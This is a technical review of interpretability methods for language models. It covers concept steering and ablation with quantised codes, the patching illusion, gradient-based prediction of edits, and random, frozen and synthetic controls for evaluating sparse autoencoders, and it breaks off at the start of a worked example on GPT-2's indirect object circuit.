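| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In the story model, the milder edit was enough to raise mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%, flowers from 0% to 90% and fire from 2.5% to 100%.

The milder edit changes few codes. The Wikipedia model has 384 heads with eight active codes each, or 3,072 per token, and the edit for video games changed 18 of them. But its effect on films and songs is uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the number of texts that mentioned films rose from 11 to 17 and the number that mentioned songs from 8 to 13, and chance could explain either increase.

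The stronger edit had effects too large to be due to chance, but it creates activations that the model never normally produces, because a head always picks eight different codes. The classifier would also accept a garbled text that mentioned football. However, the steered texts read fairly naturally and often introduced the topic only after many words, at a point where it fitted. This suggests that the codes do more than promote the same few words at every step. Even so, the model may normally choose its topic in other ways.

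### Removing a code's direction

Studies of codebooks trained on stored activations have mostly tested removal. Garg and colleagues did this for CLVQ-VAE by deleting the part of an activation x that lies along a code's vector c:

x' = x − (x·c / ‖c‖²) c

With x = (2, 1) and c = (1.5, 1.5), both x·c and ‖c‖² are 4.5, so subtracting the projection of x onto c leaves (0.5, −0.5). This removes everything along the code's direction, including anything other codes had in common with it.

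As in their tests with judges, the researchers used the code of each text's most influential token. They removed that code's direction from a vector representing the whole text. For BERT and RoBERTa, this vector was the activation of a special classification token, and for LLaMA and Qwen it was the average activation over all tokens. They had trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, to predict the text's label from the unedited vectors. They then measured its accuracy on the edited vectors without retraining it.

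One control removed a random direction, and the other removed the direction of a different code that the autoencoder had used elsewhere. The table gives the probe's accuracy. Film reviews and online comments have two classes, and news articles have four.

| Model | Texts | No edit | Text's own code | Another code | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | films | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
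| RoBERTa | comments | 91.2% | 61.3% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| RoBERTa | news | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| BERT | films | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| BERT | comments | 90.0% | 73.7% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| BERT | news | 74.6% | 64.9% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| LLaMA | films | 90.5% | 78.5% | not tested | 90.4% |
| LLaMA | comments | 84.3% | 79.3% | not tested | 84.1% |
| LLaMA | news | 89.0% | 87.6% | not tested | 89.0% |
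| Qwen | films | 87.3% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen | comments | 83.1% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen | news | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |

In all 12 cases, removing the text's own code did more damage than removing a random direction, but a random direction is an easy baseline to beat. RoBERTa's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of a vector's squared length, and removing it changes very little. Codes are averages of vectors that stay close to real activations, so their directions probably include much of what all activations have in common. Removing that shared part could impair the probe whatever the code means.

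Removing another code is a more useful comparison because it shares this problem. Removing the text's own code did more damage in eight of nine cases, so part of the effect is specific to that code. But in Qwen's vectors, removing another code caused a drop 64% as large for films and 72% as large for comments, and a larger drop for news. The researchers also favoured codes that were far from the text's own, which probably made this control too weak.

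The same issue complicates a comparison with sparse autoencoders. Removing the directions of the ten strongest latents left accuracy on LLaMA almost unchanged, and Garg and colleagues suggest this is because concepts split across many latents. But their sparse autoencoder subtracted the average activation first, so its latents describe differences from the average, while the codes include the average. Subtracting the average before removing either kind of direction would make the comparison fairer.

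### Why accuracy can fall to 6%

On film reviews, removing the code's direction from RoBERTa's vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to 5.9%. The edited vectors still contain the information about whether a review was positive, because reversing the probe's answers would make about 94% of them right. If the edit had destroyed that information, the probe would have had to guess and would have been right about 50% of the time.

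For example, suppose that positive reviews have the vector (3, 1) and negative ones (1, 3), and that the probe classifies a review as positive when the first number is larger. Positive reviews have the code (1, 0) and negative ones have (0, 1). Removing each review's own code turns (3, 1) into (0, 1) and (1, 3) into (1, 0). The probe now misclassifies every review, although the two classes are still perfectly separated.

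The edit depends on the text's code, and the code depends partly on the class, so the choice of what to remove puts information about the class back into the vector. Removing one fixed direction from every text would avoid this. The result still shows that the codes' directions affect the probe's predictions, but a drop to 6% does not show that the edit removed more information than if accuracy had dropped to 50%. The same applies to RoBERTa on news articles, where accuracy fell to 9.9%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four classes.

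The experiment also tests the probe rather than the language model, because RoBERTa never ran on the edited vectors. The probe learned only from unedited vectors, and it may rely on information that RoBERTa ignores.

### Removing concepts from the last layer

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing the model's own output with VQLC. They applied the same formula in the last layer, to the activation from which the model makes its prediction, removing the average of all encoded activations with the same code. They recorded how much the model's confidence changed and how often its prediction changed. The next table compares the change in confidence for VQLC, K-means and hierarchical clustering. Its last column gives the share of predictions that changed with VQLC.

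| Model | Texts | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | films | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 | 45.6% |
| RoBERTa | comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa | news | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 | 87.5% |
| BERT | films | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 | 48.0% |
| BERT | comments | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 | 49.8% |
| BERT | news | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 | 87.9% |
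| LLaMA | films | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 36.9% |
| LLaMA | comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 13.6% |
| LLaMA | news | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 35.4% |
| Qwen | films | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 8.3% |
| Qwen | comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 15.8% |
| Qwen | news | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 19.6% |

VQLC caused the largest change in confidence in 7 of the 12 cases, including 5 of the 6 with LLaMA and Qwen. The results for RoBERTa and BERT are weak evidence about which method is better, because all three methods come close to the drop in confidence expected if the model lost all its evidence, apart from K-means with BERT on news. For a model that was nearly certain, that drop is about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. The last layer of a model fine-tuned to classify reviews may contain little besides the class, in which case removing an average of similar activations would have this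 effect whatever the concept was.

Yu and colleagues did not test a random direction or the direction of another code. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the change depends on the concept.

Their comparison with sparse autoencoders also shows that the measured effect depends heavily on how the edit is made. For news articles in Gemma-3-4B, they grouped tokens by their strongest latent and removed the direction of the group's average activation, which changed confidence by 0.021. Setting the strongest latent to zero and decoding the result changed it by 0.197, slightly more than VQLC's 0.180. They don't describe adding the reconstruction error back, so this error may explain part of the difference.

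### When a successful edit misleads

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem, known as the patching illusion, in separate work from 2024. It arises when an edit combines a part of the activation that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with another part that can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries information from the first part into the second.

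In a small example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, prompt A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and prompt B produces (0, 0, 0). The rest of the model adds the second and third numbers, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number differs between the prompts, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second is 0 for both prompts, so the third causes the difference in output.

Now suppose that an autoencoder has found the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The experimenter patches what A has along this direction into B:

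h_B + v(v·(h_A − h_B)) = (1, 1, 0)

The output for B is now 1, the same as for A. The direction also distinguishes the two prompts, so it passes both the correlation and editing tests. But the third number, which the model uses, is still 0. Patching the numbers from A into B one at a time exposes the mistake, because only the third changes the output to 1.

The example shows that the illusion is possible, but doesn't show that trained autoencoders often produce it. Swapping one code for another can have the same flaw, because it adds the fixed vector q' − q, which may combine a part the model ignores with one that is normally inactive. The risk seems lower in the finite state machine experiment, where the model already used each replacement code in normal operation.

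The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because removing it has little effect, when backups may be compensating for the loss, as they did for the name mover heads. In the finite state machine example, swapping codes in only one MLP block would have made the state codes look unimportant. Before concluding that a unit doesn't matter, it's worth simultaneously editing all the places that seem to hold the same information, or ablating the suspected backups first.

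### Predicting the effect of an edit

Testing every unit takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually edit only the units whose activity best matches the behaviour of interest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that how well a unit's activity matches the behaviour doesn't determine what editing the unit will do.

Suppose that an activation's first two numbers are x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ is 0 on all natural text. A model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ + 5x₂ would agree on every natural prompt. Adding 1 to x₂ would leave the first model's output unchanged but raise the second's by 5. No statistic based on natural activations and outputs could distinguish the two models. Guo and colleagues prove that whenever the average edit moves activations in a direction along which they don't naturally vary, such statistics cannot in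 general determine even whether the output will go up or down.

With access to the model's weights, researchers can use the gradient instead. It gives the rate at which the output F changes as each number in the activation changes. For an edit that adds Δ to the activation, the predicted effect is:

predicted change in F = Δ · ∇F(h)

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every latent. Predictions from this gradient are exact only for very small edits, because the gradient changes as the activation moves.

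Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one sparse autoencoder per model. The tasks included indirect object identification. For the approach based on natural activity, they fitted a straight line relating the output to how strongly the activation at the final position pointed along a latent's direction. They then set individual latents to zero. When this changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with only 17% to 35% for the straight line.

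Many latents were active only earlier in the prompt. The line predicted no effect for them, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so the line's low figures are not a reason to reverse its predictions. The line also overestimated the effects of adding a small amount of a latent's direction, typically by a factor of more than 100.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, but the broader pattern is similar. In every combination of model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen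 by correlation.

The same method can save time with a codebook, because multiplying q' − q by the gradient estimates the effect of every possible swap from one backward pass. The most promising swaps still need to be tested directly, because two codes can be far apart and the estimates are less accurate for large edits. In the steering experiments, the gradient almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly for edits as large as a latent's highest observed strength, but for edits five times larger, most of its estimates were off by more than half of the actual effect.

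A correct prediction doesn't rule out the patching illusion either. In the example with three numbers, the gradient is (0, 1, 1) and the edit is (1, 1, 0), so the predicted change is 1, which matches the actual change. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gradient as a measure of what an edit does, and leave open whether the latent is part of the model's normal mechanism.

### Controls for an editing experiment

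Four controls cover the most common problems:

- Make an edit that changes nothing, by encoding the activation and writing it back with the same units. If the method keeps the reconstruction error, the output should be identical, and any difference points to a bug. If it doesn't, the difference measures the damage from compression.
- Make a random edit of equal size, by adding a random vector as long as D(z' − z) or q' − q. Because random directions may miss everything the model uses, also try swapping in an unrelated code that is about as far away as the intended one.
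- Use replacement values from natural text, such as the code that the model had at the same position in a similar sentence. Zeros, very large strengths and repeated copies of a code can all produce activations that the model never encounters.
- Measure effects off target. If a code stands for a repeated name, swapping it should change the model's preference between the two names but have little effect on its predictions in text without repeated names. Wider damage would make the code less specific, even if the intended effect is real.

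## Comparing trained codes with random and synthetic controls

An autoencoder can score well on the usual tests even when some of its parts are random. A score therefore means little until we know what a random or partly random autoencoder would get on the same test.

### Why a good score needs a comparison

Suppose we label 100 sentences according to whether a name is repeated and look for the latent that best matches the labels. Even if every latent were on or off at random, with equal probability, the best of 73,728 would match about 71 of the labels. Testing that latent on new sentences would show that the match was luck, because its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

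A comparison with random latents is needed to show how much the autoencoder's training added, even when latents are tested on new sentences. A latent with random weights still measures something about the activation. If sentences with and without a repeated name have different average activations, some random latents will partly separate them, on new sentences as well as old ones. Such latents contain information about the concept without any training.

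Another kind of control uses synthetic data. Researchers invent a set of features, build activations from them and check whether an autoencoder finds them.

### Known features in synthetic data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both kinds of control. For the synthetic control, they drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a latent's direction was above 0.8.

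When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3).

In a second version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs only 7% to 9%, even though all four explained 71% of the variance.

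These percentages look less bad when weighted by how often each feature occurs, because the autoencoders mostly found the common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK mainly missed features that hardly ever appeared, though missing them would still matter to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

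The synthetic activations were also very crowded. If every active feature has a strength of 1, interference alone will make about 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovering features from real activations would be even harder, because real features are correlated. But their autoencoders for real activations typically used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions, which is about a third as crowded. The experiment shows that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but it can't measure what share of a real model's features an autoencoder finds.

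It also does not show that TopK is generally the best design. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
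- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The comparison used four tests. The first measured reconstruction by explained variance. In the second, a language model scored automated descriptions of 200 latents. The third, sparse probing, measured how well one latent, or a few, could predict a labelled concept such as the language of a text. The fourth, RAVEL, tested causal editing by swapping latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The RAVEL score is the average of how often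 the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
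| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 on automated descriptions, and the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper says that its baselines match trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for trained autoencoders, 0.87 compared with 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing. The baseline probing score is from the frozen decoder and the other three are from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on all four tests. Across two models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for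 probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

Random directions do better on probing than on any other test. The frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5. A latent that predicts a concept with 70% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training found the concept.

An edit that changes nothing gets an editing score of about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder version had an explained variance of 0 and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder in the table improved on 0.5 by only a quarter as much as the trained autoencoder did. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the baselines match the trained autoencoder there because none of the edits accomplished much.

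### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, so the argument depends on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the allowed distance of at least one of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that an autoencoder can do well on standard tests without learning meaningful directions.

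But a latent can capture much of a feature without getting that close to it. A direction d of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction r can be written as:

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u is another unit vector, perpendicular to r, which training can set freely. If training sets u to a feature's direction, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent's similarity is almost 30 times what we would expect by chance. Editing the latent then moves the activation substantially along the feature's direction. The rest of the movement is in a random direction, to which the model is probably much less sensitive.

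Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The next table also gives the largest learned part that each limit allows. Its last row is for a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, like those the soft-frozen versions started from. The frozen decoder in the previous table instead had random directions that followed the spread of real activations, which improved its reconstruction.

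| Minimum similarity to start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They emphasise how little the editing score falls as the limit tightens to 0.95. The larger drop comes in the last row, where the learned part disappears. Allowing a learned part of 0.31 raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681 and explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691. This small learned part seems to contribute substantially to both measures, so the soft-frozen decoder's success doesn't show that random directions are enough.

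In both decoder baselines, the encoder is still free to learn which inputs activate each latent. The description and probing tests depend only on those activations, so the frozen encoder is the better control for them, and its descriptions were much worse. The description test was also fairly easy, because its inactive passages were random rather than near misses.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them test by test, which accounts for the different ways in which the baselines are random.

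### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Freezing part of an autoencoder tests whether the autoencoder's training matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the transformer's training by fitting TopK autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained model's token embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token. In another control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the autoencoder had no consistent tokens to find.

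In the largest model, descriptions of latents scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. The scores for the trained model and the random copies differed more in the smallest model.

The likely reason is that a random transformer still preserves a good deal of its input. The same word starts from the same vector each time, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. If the starting vectors are sparse sums of features, multiplying them by a random matrix W doesn't change that:

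W(Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ(Wfⱼ)

The features have new directions but the same strengths. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network's nonlinear steps can make activations look sparser than the input. They do not establish which effect matters more.

In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The control therefore gives more reason to doubt a label such as "the word 'bottle'" than one such as "a repeated name", which has to cover many different names.

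Some earlier results seem to conflict with this. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the wider gap in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because words with specific meanings are rare, while useful chess concepts such as forks need not be rare.

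In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter summarised replies from Karvonen and other researchers, who accepted the results but thought the description method partly explained them. Heap and colleagues likewise conclude only that average description scores miss a real difference between trained and random models.

### An audit of the standard tests

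These comparisons are only as reliable as the tests they use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used test suite for sparse autoencoders. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. The last column shows the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

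| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | how well a latent predicts a labelled concept, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, five latents | the same for five latents, on 113 datasets and with more careful fitting | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | how well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
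| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | whether removing latents corrects a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | whether removing latents for one class, such as a profession, spares the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

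By this standard, the 0.029 difference on single-latent probing between Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their frozen decoder would be too small to trust from one run each. They averaged three runs, and the difference was still not significant.

Chanin then tested autoencoders at many points during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse as training went on. Spurious correlation removal scores also fell for two of four autoencoders when the test removed 10 latents, its usual setting. If these scores accurately measured quality, they would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse.

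Most of the tests also failed to separate similar designs. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained from three random starts. Apart from measures of reconstruction, only sae-probes and RAVEL reliably distinguished the versions. On several other tests, a different version scored best for each random start.

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also checked the tests on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Across 35 trained autoencoders and a few controls, scores from single-latent probing of individual features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. The correlation was −0.03 for targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting. It was 0.65 for spurious correlation removal when the test removed 10 latents, but −0.64 when it removed 500. Even with 10 removed,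 an ideal autoencoder that had the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated description and RAVEL need real text and a real model, so Chanin could not check them this way.

Chanin advises against using the two removal tests and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. But probing accuracy can saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder identified individual synthetic features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can also rank trained autoencoders fairly well and still give a random one a high score, so sae-probes needs a frozen baseline too.

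### Do the same latents come back?

If latents are features of the transformer, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones even if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two such autoencoders by encoder weights and again by decoder direction, each time making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

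Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 latents, shared only 42% of their latents. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and a higher k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. L1 autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones.

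Some unmatched latents had good descriptions. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. Each autoencoder had therefore missed interpretable latents that another found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

However, not all latents are equally unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model, dictionary size and matching rule differed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a match.

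Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable latents were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, and removing them damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing even four times as many unstable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

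Together, the unstable latents covered a similar region of the activation space in each autoencoder, so they were not simply noise. Each autoencoder divided that region differently, much as two maps of the same town can use differently rotated grids. The region may therefore be meaningful even though its individual latents are not.

Similarity scores also need a random comparison. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, so random directions are very unlikely to meet a threshold of 0.7. Average similarities can be more misleading. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes cases where, after limited training, reconstruction seemed to have settled but the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of that for random dictionaries.

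When a latent seems to track repeated names, training a second autoencoder is a low-compute way to check whether the latent reappears. If it doesn't, its label may describe an accident of one training run. The label could still be wrong if the latent does reappear, because the training objective can cause the same error in every run, as with absorption.

### When a dictionary can be identified

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, clarify when repeated training should produce the same result. They prove that two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and equally good reconstructions but activate different latents on the same input. The cancelling groups described earlier are an example, since a single latent or a pair of latents can produce the same vector.

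They also prove that the dictionary and the active latents are nearly unique, apart from order and sign, if three conditions hold. Reconstruction error must be low, and the latents must appear in varied combinations. The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, must also have nearly perpendicular directions, which rules out groups of latents that cancel one another.

Ordinary autoencoders fall well short of this. In Pythia-160M, matched latents in two TopK autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on the same token had an average overlap of 0.40 (the number active in both divided by the number active in either). With 40 latents active in each autoencoder, about 23 were shared. A version that allowed negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 shared latents, but reconstructed slightly worse. A more powerful encoder gave almost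 perfect agreement on synthetic data, but on Pythia-160M it reduced the overlap to 0.38, even though it reconstructed best of all.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in enough different combinations. They then prove that any dictionary smaller than this list that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will recover the features that are common enough compared with the total frequency of the features it has no room for.

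If this is right, features found by a small autoencoder should also appear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

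These results support the theory's predictions but don't show that its assumptions are true, and they may not apply to the internal activations of a model such as GPT-2. They do fit the other evidence. The features that autoencoders recovered in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data were the common ones, and common latents were more likely to reappear in Gerasimov and colleagues' repeated runs. A larger dictionary can contain more stable latents but a smaller share of them, because it also adds many rare latents.

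### Comparison with supervised probes

If we already know which concept we are looking for, we can skip the autoencoder and train a probe directly on labelled activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in four conditions where they expected autoencoders to help: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder latents sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the best performance the set could achieve.

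The autoencoders also seemed useful at first for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. One earlier advantage seems to have come from comparison with a weak baseline. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, latents pooled over a whole text looked less impressive once Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the ordinary probe a good way to combine tokens.

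We might expect this, because latents are calculated from the activation and so cannot contain any information that it lacks. They can help only by making that information easier to learn from. A probe trained on labels can find the best direction for its concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions without labels for that concept.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that the negative results concern known concepts, and autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. For example, an auditor might want to know what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher what in a set of records predicts an illness. Nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so a supervised probe can't make the initial discovery.

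The reply is convincing about the purpose of the tool, but it makes random controls more important. Labels show whether the answer is right for a known concept, but the first evidence for a discovered one is often a plausible description, which partly random autoencoders and random transformers can also produce. Once someone has named the concept, they can label new examples and test whether the latent still predicts the labels, using an ordinary probe for comparison.

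### Controls for quantised codes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, but researchers have run a few similar controls on quantised codes. Tamkin and colleagues tested their codes on a finite state machine, where the correct answer was known. Garg and colleagues compared the effect of removing a text's code with that of removing a random direction or another code. Both Garg and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also compared their codes with simpler clustering methods. It is still largely unknown how trained codes compare with those from a random codebook, a random transformer or a second training run.

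Freezing the codebook alone would not be very informative, because a trainable encoder and decoder can adapt to almost any fixed set of codes. Finite scalar quantisation relies on this. A better control would also fix how activations are assigned to codes. For example, we could use 32 randomly chosen real activations as the codebook and give each token the nearest one. Even without training, tokens with similar activations would share a code, and many of the resulting groups might be easy to describe. If trained codes don't clearly beat these, we can learn little about the training from their descriptions.

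Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data would also be unsuitable for testing a bottleneck that uses one code per token, because 20 of the 3,200 features are active at once and no code could stand for a single feature. A fairer test would use data with a few properties that each take a small number of values, such as a name and a position, and check which properties the codes preserve.

To compare two training runs, we can match each code in the first run with the code in the second run that shares the most tokens with it. Very common codes will overlap by chance, so we should repeat the comparison after shuffling the second run's codes among the tokens.

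A small codebook has the advantage of leaving less room for luck. In the example with 100 labelled sentences, if a coin toss decided whether each code or latent was active on each sentence, the best of 32 codes would match about 60 labels, compared with about 71 for the best of 73,728 latents.

Random edits are an important control too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* describes a small network that forecasts the price swings implied by stock options. Standard methods found sparse latents for five groups of concepts. These were stable across training runs, and probes could read three of the concepts from the latents. The researchers also patched individual latents and compared the effects with those of patching random latents. Patching the latents for how far an option's strike price was from the market price had 4.49 times the effect of the random baseline.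 Patching the latents for the other four groups had no more effect than patching random ones.

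## A worked example with quantised codes and the indirect object circuit

We can check quantised codes against a known answer by using the published circuit for indirect object identification. Charlie O'Neill (2024) tried this on GPT-2 Small in *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, a forum post about a few days' work. The post describes the mistakes along with the results, so we can see where each result came from.

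O'Neill's idea was to turn each prompt into a short list of integers by recording the residual stream at every layer and replacing each vector with one integer code. He would then look for codes that distinguished IOI prompts from other text. If those codes came from the layers in the published circuit, the method would have located the circuit without anyone inspecting the heads one by one.

### The first run

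O'Neill used 500 IOI prompts as positive examples and 500 random texts from the Pile as negative examples. He ran GPT-2 Small on each and saved the residual stream at the last token before the first layer and after each of the 12 layers, which gave 13 vectors per prompt. He trained a VQ-VAE on the 10,400 vectors from 80% of the prompts, with one codebook shared across all layers. Each prompt then became a sequence of 13 codes.

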